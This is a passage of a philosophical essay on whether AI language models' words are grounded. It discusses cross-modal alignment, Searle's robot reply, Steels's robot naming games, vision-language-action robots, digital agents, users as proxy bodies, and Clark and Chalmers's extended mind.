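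Some of the results that Ramidi and Scharp collect are striking. Kaarina Aho and colleagues built a simulated learner that knew which words went with which images for some concepts. It then had to match two new words with two new images by choosing the pairing that best aligned the similarities among words with those among images. The learner was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another group matched a vision model to a language model without any known pairs, and used the matching to sort pictures into ten categories. It was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other results are weak. In one comparison of word vectors with brain activity recorded as people listened to stories, the correlations were below 0.1.

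Ramidi and Scharp explain alignment by causes. Mountains and trails occur together in the world, so people experience them together and write about them together, and so the words end up close together in a model's vectors. One can put a number on this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

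If "mountain" appears in 1 per cent of passages, "trail" in 2 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent, they appear together 25 times as often as chance would predict. Mountains and trails will appear together similarly often in photographs, relative to chance, because the passages and photographs depict the same places. Ramidi and Scharp think this is enough to solve the symbol grounding problem. In their view, a model's words are grounded if they have the right patterns of co-occurrence with the right causes.

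Ramidi and Scharp distinguish their view from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality itself. They object that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, although dragons do not exist. They say the shared structure reflects the world as people experience and describe it.

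The dragon is also a problem for their own theory. If no dragon caused the word's pattern, they need to explain how the word comes to be about dragons. Their answer is only a sketch, in which it is enough for a word to belong to a system that people created by dealing with the world. They also don't explain in detail what makes a cause the right one, the difficulty that sunburn raised for causal theories of reference. The patterns alone could not determine what words are about. If three items are evenly spaced along a line, swapping the two at the ends leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances cannot determine which end is which. Large sets of concepts are less symmetrical, which is why matching becomes easier as they grow, but even a unique match between two structures does not obviously make one about the other.

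Their reply to Bender and Koller is also weaker than they suggest. They say the octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to by taking pictures with a camera, arranging them by similarity and searching for the transformation that fits them to the words. This method needs no teacher, but the camera gives the octopus a sense. The example suggests that text needs surprisingly little help from perception to be connected to things, but it doesn't show that text needs none.

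Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge other possible explanations for the alignment. Most systems use similar training methods, which may push any data towards a similar geometry, and small changes to training can reduce or destroy the match. Some measures of similarity show agreement between structures whose overall shapes differ. People also produced all the data, and the cameras they used were built for light that human eyes can see. This last point is awkward for Huh's group, but it is roughly what Ramidi and Scharp's own explanation predicts. Most of their evidence comes from older systems. They deliberately leave out the latest multimodal models, which train on images paired with captions and so align the two by design.

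### Does matching people show that words mean anything to a model?

Matching human ratings does not show that words mean anything to a model. A spreadsheet containing the ratings from Xu's two surveys would match them perfectly, yet nobody would say that "flower" means anything to a spreadsheet. The models did something harder by recovering much of the same information from text that mostly isn't about ratings. This shows that the text contained information about how people experience flowers and that training extracted it, but both could be true of a system to which flowers mean nothing. When Hauptman's group asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate for an instruction manual, its output stated that most manuals it had "seen" had a base colour, an accent colour and black text. That is a sensible description of manuals, but if the model was trained only on text, it had not seen any.

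Matching sighted people's answers is not necessary for meaning either. Half of the blind participants in Kim's 2021 study did not call bananas yellow, but the word "banana" was still meaningful to them.

Defenders of models can reply that their critics have not said what further evidence would satisfy them. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* comes close to this reply. It argues that if no one can measure a difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to whether language models can help explain human thinking. This argument does not directly address what words mean to the model, but it fairly challenges anyone who would deny meaning to a model no matter what it did.

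The reply works less well against critics who have specified what is missing. Enactivists say it is a system that has to keep itself in existence. Researchers can settle whether a machine is such a system by examining how it is built and maintained, without asking it to rate words. Harnad still holds in *Language writ large* (2025) that models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. Under his behavioural test, a system could show that it had some by picking out a ripe strawberry from a bowl of fruit on request, which no text-only model can attempt without additional equipment.

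## Does a robot body or a digital environment ground a system's words?

A robot with a camera and an arm can at least try to pick out a ripe strawberry. The idea that such a machine might mean something by "strawberry" is as old as the Chinese room, and Searle discussed it in 1980 as "the robot reply". According to the reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents it, if the computer were put inside a robot that sees and moves about, its symbols would be causally connected to the things they apply to. The robot would then understand, unlike Schank's story program.

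Searle answered the robot reply by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He goes on matching shapes by rule and understands no more than before. He also pointed out that anyone who thinks the camera and motors are needed has admitted that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

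This is a good answer to the claim that the robot understands, but it is less relevant to whether the robot's symbols refer to anything. The man receives one squiggle when a hamburger is in front of the camera and a different one when a horse is. His ignorance does not remove that connection, so the robot's symbols might refer to hamburgers even if nobody inside understands them.

Harnad objected that Searle can do a program's symbol matching but not the camera's work, because turning light into a signal is a physical process rather than rule-following. Searle could reply that he needs to do only the processing that comes after the camera. In a modern robot, that is nearly all of the processing, since the camera turns light into numbers almost at once.

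### Robots without symbols

Rodney Brooks, whose group built Cog, took a more radical view in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), which held that only physical grounding gives a system's internal processing a place to "bottom out", and so gives it meaning. His robots largely did without symbols. They acted directly on what they sensed instead of consulting an internal description of the world.

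Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, gives an example of this style of design, a robot that avoids obstacles although no part of it stands for "obstacle". The more infrared light an obstacle reflects onto the robot's right-hand sensor, the slower its left motor turns, so the robot veers left.

Such a robot copes well with chair legs, but it has no words to ground. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), say that Brooks only postponed the grounding problem, which returns as soon as a robot needs even an elementary language. Kirsh, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), accepts that a creature without concepts can manage in fairly complex surroundings, but thinks there is a limit to what it could do.

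### The guessing game

Steels meant the title of his chapter seriously. He thought robots had been connecting words to the world since the early 1970s, when a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Shakey's programmers had decided in advance what "big" and "pyramid" would mean. Later robots learned from labelled examples, but Steels thought this didn't solve the problem either, because people still chose the examples and supplied the words. In his view, a solution required robots that came up with both the words and the categories on their own.

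Steels and his students first tried this in the Talking Heads experiment, in which software agents looked at coloured shapes through swivelling cameras and made up names for what they saw. A word such as "malewina" might mean roughly "high up, far to the left and not very red". A later version used small humanoid robots and dealt only with colour. Each round goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One becomes the speaker at random and privately picks a sample.
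2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. A category is a region around a typical colour. If no existing category singles out the sample, the speaker creates a new one.
3. The speaker says its word for the category, or strings together random syllables to make one, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the category it connects with that word and points to the sample that fits.
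5. If the hearer is right, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. If it is wrong, they weaken the link they used. A hearer that did not know the word uses the outcome to guess its meaning.

In one experiment, 20 agents played many rounds, and their success rate rose to nearly 100%. The agents used successful words more often, which made those words more successful, and the group settled on a shared vocabulary. Their categories also became more alike, though never identical. When agents only practised telling samples apart, without naming them, they learned to do it, but their categories varied much more between agents.

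The words came to pick out regions of colour that were useful for telling the samples apart. If the researchers put out only shades of blue, the agents developed fine distinctions among blues. Nobody had given the agents the words or told them where one colour ended and the next began. This is a real advance on Shakey, and it provides much of what Harnad asked for in his first two steps, because the agents can discriminate and identify what they name.

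Steels thought the explanation of meaning lay in how a system is organised, and that Searle was wrong to look for it in biochemistry. He compared meaning to money, which nobody explains by the metal in the coins and which kept working when the euro replaced the franc.

The body's contribution was modest. When Steels presented the work at a workshop, Lawrence Shapiro asked what role the body played, since people could play the same game sitting around a table. Steels answered that the players would still have to perceive and point. He added that bodies matter more for expressions such as "my left" and "your left", which agents in another experiment developed because they saw the same scene from different positions. The agents in these experiments also did not always have their own bodies. To run larger populations, the researchers often loaded one agent into a robot for a game, saved its state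 afterwards and loaded another.

The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gained by using words in the same way. Steels replied that their communication would otherwise fail. This is true, but when a game fails, the only effect on the agents is that some of their scores go down. Steels had written that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, as the colour of a mushroom is to someone who does not want to be poisoned. Colour was important in the guessing game because the researchers had designed a game about colour. In *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, Steels (2012) was more cautious and said that only some aspects of the problem were solved.

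### Did anyone build the meaning in?

Three years before Steels announced his solution, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set out a strict test for any such claim, which they called the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, designers may not install meanings in an agent beforehand, and no one who already has meanings may supply them from outside. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these already contains meanings.

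Taddeo and Floridi found that none of eight proposals, including Harnad's, met the condition. They argued that a network cannot arrive at the category "quadruped animal" without help. If a trainer corrects its answers, the trainer supplies the category. If it learns without correction, somebody still has to build in the biases that guide it and check whether its groupings make sense.

They also considered a version of the guessing game by Steels's collaborator Paul Vogt. They concluded that it shows how two robots come to share symbols that are already grounded, but not how the symbols became grounded. They said that adding more learners who each have only a Chinese dictionary does not make the task any easier. The comparison seems unfair because Steels's robots form their colour categories from what their cameras pick up, and the dictionary learner has nothing comparable.

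Taddeo and Floridi's objection to a different system, CLARION, is more damaging to Steels's work. CLARION learned by trial and error from rewards and punishments, and they pointed out that its programmer had decided what counted as a goal, a success or a failure. Steels's team likewise decided that the robots should play a game and what counted as winning it. Steels therefore did not meet the condition if a goal is already a kind of meaning, though he came close if only words and categories count.

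A newborn baby would also have trouble meeting the stricter reading, because she is born hungry, with cells in her eyes that respond to colour, and her parents later supply most of her words. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that the condition cannot be fulfilled, even by the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed, and that the role of goals in a system needs rethinking. Enactivists would say that the baby differs from the robot because her hunger is her own rather than something an experimenter gave her. On their view, Steels showed how agents can agree on words without a teacher but did not explain why they would have anything to say.

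### Robots that start with language

Steels's robots started without any words, but engineers now usually start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

An early example is SayCan, a Google system from 2022. If a user asks it to clear up a spill, a language model scores possible actions by how useful they sound, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to score how feasible each is at that moment. The system multiplies the two scores. Finding a sponge might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, which gives 0.54. Fetching a vacuum cleaner might score 0.7 and 0.1, which gives 0.07, so the robot looks for the sponge.

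In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) allowed that SayCan's descriptions of actions could be called grounded, since they mediate between perception and action. But he pointed out that its language model had learned from text alone, before it was connected to a robot, and not as children learn to talk, by talking to other people while doing things with them.

Since then, developers have moved to vision-language-action models, in which a single system turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They start with a model trained on text and images from the web. People then steer robots by remote control through tasks such as folding a shirt, while the developers record the camera images, the instruction and the arm movements. Training on these recordings adjusts the model to produce similar movements in similar situations.

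Google DeepMind's 2023 model RT-2 divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and treats each step as a token, so it outputs a movement in the same way that it outputs a word. If a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres to either side, each step is slightly under a millimetre. Other designs attach a second, smaller network that generates smooth movements.

The American company Physical Intelligence described a model of this second kind, π0.5, in 2025. Robots running the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model first predicts the next subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements to carry it out. Only a small part of its training data came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included data from other kinds of robots and web images with captions or questions. When the researchers left out the web data, the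 robot was worse at following instructions about kinds of objects missing from the robot data. Learning about such objects from captions evidently helped the model find them with a gripper.

Shanahan's point about the order of learning still holds for these systems, because both π0.5 and Google DeepMind's 2025 Gemini Robotics models grew out of models that had learned language before they controlled a body. Unlike in SayCan, where nothing the robot did altered the language model, training on movement in the newer systems can change the same network that processes the words. Late in 2025, Physical Intelligence described a successor to π0.5 that improves by learning from its own attempts at jobs such as making espresso and from people's corrections. People still decide what the robot should make and whether an attempt has succeeded.

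Some evidence shows how training on action affects a model's language, and it is mostly discouraging. Zhongyi Zhou and colleagues reported in *ChatVLA* (2025) that training a model on robot data alone largely destroyed its ability to answer questions about pictures. Adding some image-and-text material restored much of this ability, so they suspected that the knowledge had survived but become disconnected. In the same year, Danny Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found that attaching a new movement network to a trained model, and letting the network's errors adjust the whole system, slowed learning and weakened the transfer of knowledge from the web. They stopped those errors from reaching the older part of the model, which they trained separately on web material and on movements encoded as tokens.

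Engineers have had to prevent robot training from damaging a model's language abilities, which is awkward for the view that a body enriches a model's words. But these experiments measured how much of those abilities a model keeps, not whether the word "cup" means more to it after it has lifted cups. A fairer comparison would train one copy of a model on videos with recorded movements and another on the same videos without the movements, then ask both about cups that are slippery, too full or too hot to hold.

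Robot training makes a difference on some accounts of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière denied that a robot arm guarantees reference if it only carries out a language model's commands, which is roughly what SayCan's arm did. In a vision-language-action model, training strengthens internal states that vary with a cup's position because those states help the arm reach it. That appears to meet both of their conditions, although it does not give the model a stake in the cup.

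### Ma and Narayanan's argument

If what matters is that actions have consistent consequences, a physical body may be unnecessary. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, called robotics neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for research on agents, partly because experiments there are cheap. In 2026, Ma and Narayanan developed a similar idea into a general argument.

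They define an agent as something that continuously senses and acts in an environment, so that its actions affect what it senses next. Grounding gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols. Embodiment is spatial presence in the physical world. An agent is intelligent if it has the four properties in the table.

| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it does not need a body |
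|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because something outside the symbols has to make some states better than others | The better state can be a digital one |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text from its statistics alone |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to find out what its actions change | A digital environment can respond to actions just as consistently |
| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent needs to know which results are better | Programs have learned chess by trial and error |

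Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. Their case is stronger for the claim about embodiment. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and something without a body could have all four, then intelligence does not require a body. But to show that intelligence requires grounding, they would also have to show that nothing can be intelligent without the properties that need grounding. They argue that the four properties together satisfy each of five well-known definitions of intelligence, and that prediction alone satisfies none. Some other combination of properties might still be enough.

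Ma and Narayanan also consider the objection that a digital environment carries too little information to stand in for reality. Part of their answer is that, by the sampling theorem, a digital recording can capture a continuous signal without loss if it samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Human hearing stops at around 20,000 cycles a second, so slightly over 40,000 samples a second are enough for audible sound. This is a good reply to the claim that digital signals must leave something out because they come in separate steps, but it does not help with knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe strawberry. They concede that learning physical intuition without a body would be extremely inefficient, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems.

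Much of their argument depends on how they define embodiment. The definition leaves out the hardware of an agent on a server because the agent's program could run on another machine. But so could a robot's program, as Steels's team showed each time it moved an agent into a different robot. By this standard, it is hard to see why a robot's program should count as embodied. A robot might count because its program senses and acts through physical devices, but a server has some of those too.

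Ma and Narayanan also say that interaction solves the problem of the Chinese room, because an agent that changes things and gets feedback can learn about causes. That may well explain how an agent becomes more capable. But Searle's man in the robot already had such feedback, and Searle denied that it gave him any understanding. Anyone arguing that a system's words mean something to it would have to answer Searle, but someone arguing only that it is intelligent would not, since a system might solve problems brilliantly without its words meaning anything to it.

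### The agent that has to earn money

Ma and Narayanan illustrate their view with a language model that works on the internet. It runs on a server, keeps files as a memory, and writes and runs its own code. A cooperative person sets its goals and carries out its instructions when a website requires a human, but all the ideas have to come from the agent. Its task is to make a set amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or data processing, or build small programs and charge for access. It would compare what each method earns, expand the profitable ones and try new ones.

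Some of this agent's words would be connected to something other than text. Suppose it deletes a file called "invoice" and a program that needs the file stops working. The file was a pattern on a disc, and its absence has effects whatever anyone takes the word to mean. The agent can tell files apart, identify them and find out what happens when they are missing, so "file", "delete" and "error" seem good candidates for direct grounding in a digital world. "Strawberry" is not a good candidate, because the agent could sell a thousand boxes of strawberries online and still know how they feel and taste only from descriptions and photographs.

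"Money" falls between the two. Most money is now a set of entries in computer systems, and the agent can watch a balance change as directly as any banker can. But a banker also knows what it is like to need money for rent. In a footnote, Ma and Narayanan assume that computation and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs almost nothing. This is reasonable in an argument about intelligence, but it removes the one thing the agent might have needed money for. If the agent had to pay for its own server, its earnings would affect whether it kept running. But somebody could still restart it from a saved copy, so it would not be precarious in the enactivists' sense.

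Ma and Narayanan's examples of grounded value also include value that comes from other people. They count training on human preferences as a way for a system to learn which answers are better. Since people decide what "better" means, the system is mapping meaning rather than generating it.

### Does a laptop already have a body?

The computer scientist Pei Wang rejects the contrast between embodied robots and disembodied computers. In *Embodiment: Does a Laptop Have a Body?* (2009), Wang argues that a laptop does have a body, because it senses through its keyboard and touchpad and acts through its screen and speaker. Pressing a key is a physical event, and the user is as much a part of the physical world as the floor a robot rolls across.

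For Wang, the important difference between robots and other computer systems is that a robot's physical surroundings do not adjust to its limits. Users of a traditional program learn to type only what it can accept, and they get the blame if it crashes. A robot has to respond, in the time available, to whatever it encounters. Wang therefore redefines an embodied system as one whose behaviour and symbol meanings depend on its experience, and whose designers have not restricted that experience unrealistically.

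Wang's own reasoning program, NARS, was meant to satisfy this definition on an ordinary laptop. It receives statements, questions and goals as sentences in a formal language, and has to work with limited knowledge, memory and time. The meaning of "Garfield" to NARS is the role the name has played in its experience so far, including its links with "cat", "cartoon character" and "lazy". A copy of the program with a camera would also connect the name to images, so the name would have a different meaning for that copy. Wang thinks it would be meaningful to both. In his view, Harnad's dictionary is a poor comparison for a system that talks to people, because a dictionary never changes, while the system gets feedback on what it has said.

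This difference is important, but the feedback that NARS received was also in sentences. If a user tells it that Garfield is not a dog, the correction works because the user knows cats and comic strips. The program learns from its own experience, but the user supplies the standard of correctness. Wang shows that having a robot's body does not determine whether a system learns from its experience. This leaves open whether learning from experience is enough for meaning.

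### The case for embodied AI

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, argue that general intelligence needs agents that live in the world and learn by acting on it. They think language models invent facts because, without a sense of care, the models cannot properly care about the truth. In their view, correcting the outputs or training on human feedback does not address this underlying cause.

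Some of their evidence comes from a 1963 experiment with kittens. As one kitten walked, it turned a carousel that carried a second kitten around. Both received the same visual input, but only the active one developed normally. This is good evidence that kittens need to connect what they see with what they do. It is much weaker evidence about words, and weaker still about machines, which may learn in ways that kittens cannot.

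Paolo and colleagues also appeal to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what things offer an agent. A chair offers an adult a seat but may offer a toddler a climbing frame, so affordances depend on the agent's body and aims as well as on the object. They hold that an agent needs affordances to give meaning to its own world, and that learning about affordances requires embodiment. A text-only model can produce the sentence "you can sit on a chair", but it has no body to sit with, so a chair doesn't offer it a seat.

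They disagree with Ma and Narayanan less than it seems, because they count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from it and adapts to it. One of their examples is an intelligent router that learns to manage traffic on a telephone network. They also expect language models that adapt to individual users to become embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By that standard, the agent earning money on the internet could count as embodied. Ma and Narayanan would say that it is grounded but not embodied, though both sides could still agree about what it can do.

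Ma and Narayanan allow an intelligent system to be entirely uncaring, whereas Paolo and colleagues want agents that learn the value of truth by giving priority to their own continued existence and their ties with people. It is not obvious that these priorities would teach an agent to value truth. Paolo and colleagues say that the systems that recommend posts on social media are closer to embodiment than language models are, since they learn from constant interaction and their survival depends on holding people's attention. Yet those systems will recommend a false story as readily as a true one if people click on it.

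## Does the user supply a body to the tool?

A chatbot's user can do physical tasks that the chatbot cannot, such as turning a bolt. If she follows its advice and tells it what happened, the chatbot has in a sense acted on the world and received the result. Some writers conclude that chatbots already have bodies, namely their users'. Searle similarly described tools as extensions of people's purposes, though he did not think this gave the tools any understanding.

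The idea combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. A tool in skilled use becomes part of the user's body.
2. The user gives the tool's output its meaning by reading it.
3. The user connects the tool to the world by acting on its output and reporting back.

Suppose a woman's bicycle chain is slow to climb onto the larger sprockets, and she asks a chatbot, which replies that the gear cable may be slack. She tightens the cable's clamp bolt with a hex key and, as instructed, turns a small barrel on the cable half a turn anticlockwise. When she reports that the chain now climbs but rattles, the chatbot tells her to turn the barrel back a quarter turn, and the rattle stops. The chain still slips when she stands on the pedals, so the chatbot asks her to measure twelve links, which span 12 inches on a new chain. Hers span 12⅛ inches, and the chatbot replies that the chain is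 worn out. In this repair, the first claim is about the hex key, the second about the chatbot's words and the third about her reports.

### The hammer, the cane and the rake

In *Being and Time* (1927), the philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. He notices it when the head comes loose or it proves too heavy. Heidegger did not say that the hammer becomes part of the carpenter's body, and he deliberately left the body out of his discussion. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty came closer in 1945, when he wrote that a blind man used to his cane no longer perceives it as an object, because its tip has become a place where he feels things. Similarly, the woman with the hex key feels the bolt begin to grip, although she touches only the other end of the key.

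In a 1996 study, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from neurons that respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. After about five minutes of raking, the region where a visible object could trigger such a neuron had expanded to include the rake. The region shrank back a few minutes after the monkey stopped raking, even if the monkey still held the rake. Holding the rake without using it did not expand the region.

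Researchers disagree about whether this means the brain treats the rake as a longer arm. The rake may just draw the monkey's attention to the place where it is about to act. In 2004, Nicholas Holmes, Gemma Calvert and Charles Spence measured how much lights at different points along a hand-held tool interfered with people's perception of vibrations at the hand. The interference was strong only near the tool's two ends. If the brain had added the whole tool to the arm, one would expect strong interference along the shaft as well.

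Attention is a less convincing explanation for the results of a 2009 experiment by Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues. Participants picked up objects with a mechanical grabber 40 centimetres long. When they used their bare hands again, they reached more slowly than before, and they pointed to places on the arm as though the arm had grown longer.

In *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018), Luke Miller and colleagues had participants tap an object with a wooden rod about a metre long and judge where along the rod the contact had occurred. Participants could do this accurately, much as people can locate a touch on their skin. The rod vibrates differently depending on where it is struck, and a computer model of the touch receptors in the hand could recover the location from the vibrations. Miller's group concluded that the nervous system treats a tool as a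 sensory extension of the body, not merely as a link between the hand and the object.

A sceptic can accept these measurements and still deny that the tool becomes part of the body. People can often tell where a knock on a wall came from, though the wall is not part of their body, and they feel no pain when the rod snaps. In 2010 the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and Alessandro Farnè, who later worked on the rod experiment, proposed that the brain can treat an object as part of the body when controlling movement but not in perception. On that view, a grabber can change how people reach even if it never feels like part of their body.

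For the question of meaning, what changes matters more than how much it changes. In these experiments, the monkey or the person changed and the rake did not. The hex key likewise extends what the woman can feel and do, so "tight" comes to mean something a little more exact to her, though it still means nothing to the key. The first claim therefore describes how a user's body gains a tool, and it doesn't show that the tool gains a body.

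The chatbot is also a poor example of such a tool, because the woman doesn't feel the bolt through its sentences. She reads them, decides whether to believe them and then looks for the barrel.

### What the reader contributes

A printed manual with the same instructions would have helped the woman in the same way, and nobody thinks a manual knows about bicycles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an account of why people learn from meaningless outputs, and on that account she supplies all the meaning herself.

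But readers can be wrong. If she looks at the barrel from the wrong end and so turns it clockwise, she has misread the instruction, not given it a new meaning. The reader contributes her understanding of the words, but other speakers of the language help settle whether that understanding is correct.

In an example from Cappelen and Dever, a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 on a scale that runs to 1,000. The bank tells her that the score represents how creditworthy she is, and Lucie asks what *makes* it represent that.

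Saying that it reads the number that way would be a poor answer from the bank, because it could equally decide to read the number as Lucie's shoe size. The bank instead points to how the network learned. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and adjusted it repeatedly until its scores came close to theirs. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. Lucie isn't satisfied, since none of this explains why *she* got 550. But the explanation begins to answer her question about what the score means, without mentioning anyone who reads the score today.

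In the story, nobody reads the score before the bank refuses Lucie. Another part of the system uses it to reject her application. If the score got its meaning only when a person read it, it would have meant nothing when it caused her to lose her house. More plausibly, people gave the score its meaning earlier, when they assessed the old cases and built the system around them.

In the bicycle repair, the woman learns about her gears by reading the chatbot's words. Her reading does not change what the words mean, and if their meaning is derived, it does not become original. She knows everything about the bicycle that she and the chatbot know as a pair.

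### The user as eyes and hands

Unlike a manual, the chatbot could respond to a rattle. Its second instruction depended on what happened when the woman followed the first, and the third claim is based on this. In the Donders Institute's *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?*, Siddharth Chaturvedi describes users as a chatbot's sensors and effectors, the parts that detect and the parts that act, and calls this "proxy embodiment". He thinks critics who say that chatbots lack a body assume that sensing and acting have to happen at about the same pace. If a loop of sensing and acting can be slow, then chatbots have one.

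Chaturvedi mainly describes a loop slower than the woman's conversation. A chatbot's answer influences what somebody does, which changes the world a little. Some of that change eventually reaches the data developers use to train the next model. Users also send quicker signals when they like, dislike or ignore an answer.

In the slow loop, one model gives the advice and a later model learns from the result. Suppose the advice is bad and the woman ruins the thread on her barrel. She may complain on a cycling forum, the complaint may enter a training set, and a later model may be less likely to give the same advice. Similarly, a publisher may correct a manual after readers write in, but nobody would say that the readers' letters give the manual a body.

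The fast loop, inside the conversation, connects the same model to the same bicycle. Before the woman typed anything, nothing in the model was connected to her barrel in particular. Now "turn it back a quarter" is about that barrel, at least as she reads it, and the instruction would have been different if the barrel had behaved differently. Together, she and the model can find a fault that neither might have found alone, and the first two claims do not explain this gain.

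It is doubtful that the tool itself gains meaning when a user repairing a bicycle reports what happened. Her report normally becomes part of the text the model processes and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference depends on a history of selection, which one report does not provide. Training on the results of many repairs might provide it, so training could matter more for reference than the conversation does, even though the conversation is how the bicycle gets fixed.

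The woman is also much more than a sensor. A camera passes on whatever light reaches it, but by the time she passes on the word "rattles", she has recognised the sound as a rattle rather than a click and left out the colour of the frame. Harnad wanted a grounded system to do this discriminating and identifying for itself. If she sent a recording of the noise, she would leave more of this work to the model. She also bears the consequences if the repair fails, because she has to walk home.

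Chaturvedi asks where the wall of Searle's Chinese room now stands. People write the prompts, act on the answers and produce the training data, so perhaps they are inside the room with the machine. But if the woman is in the room, it contains somebody who understands, which Searle's room did not. The room as a whole can then be said to understand bicycles, in the sense that a car with a driver in it can obey a road sign, but this does not show that the rest of the room understands anything.

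### Otto's notebook

Chaturvedi appeals to the idea that a tool can become part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin their argument for this idea with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including 200 to select the button. They often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

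Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to know. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the same way that Inga's memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there.

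They list four features that make Otto a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure that the fourth condition, past endorsement, is necessary. They say that consulting a guidebook once would not be enough, and that the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people. The woman repairing her bicycle seems more like a tourist with a guidebook than like Otto. She has easy access to the chatbot, but she has never accepted its information before and should not accept it automatically now. A courier who always asked the same chatbot about her bicycle, and never questioned its replies, would be more like Otto.

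Even in the clear case, the extended mind is Otto's. Clark and Chalmers attribute the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street to him, not to his notebook. Their thesis would allow part of a chatbot to belong to the courier's mind without giving the chatbot a mind of its own.

### The mathematician's pencil

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, attack the thesis with a joke: the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that a thing is part of a mind just because it interacts closely with one. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

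Clark found the joke misleading. In a passage quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he says it is almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil or a neuron is "cognitive" by itself. A single neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of a system that does. In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication but also finds a few real disagreements.

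Clark has the better argument on the charge of fallacy. He and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because of the role its entries play, and they can play that role only if Otto has reliable contact with the notebook. They did not infer it simply because Otto always has the notebook with him. An opponent can still deny that playing this role is enough to make the notebook part of Otto's mind.

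Adams and Aizawa do deny it, partly because they hold that a process is cognitive only if it involves some original meaning. The ink in Otto's notebook has only derived meaning. Clark objected that people can think by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that these circles get their meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that circles on paper get their meaning that way, but a mental image of them may not. People would not have mental images of cars if the car had never been invented, but it does not follow that a convention gives those images their content.

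They add that a community can agree to let a yellow flag mean surrender, but it cannot agree on the meaning of a pattern of firing neurons, since it has no way to pick the pattern out. This argument makes the vectors inside a language model seem less like flags, though it does not prove that they have original meaning. People settled by convention what the word "chain" means, but nobody settled what the vectors mean, and researchers have to investigate them much as they investigate neurons.

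Another of their reasons is out of date. They argued that brains process information differently from tools, noting that a brain can handle language, recognise faces and help drive a car, whereas phones and computers cannot. Machines can now do all three, so this difference in ability no longer supports the claim, although machines may do them by different principles.

Resolving this dispute would settle whether the courier's mind includes the chatbot. Neither side was discussing whether the chatbot's words mean anything to the chatbot, so that question would remain open.

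### A library that talks

A language model is an awkward example of an extended mind because, unlike Otto's notebook, it produces something new each time it is used. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) ask what a language model is if it is neither a passive tool nor an agent.

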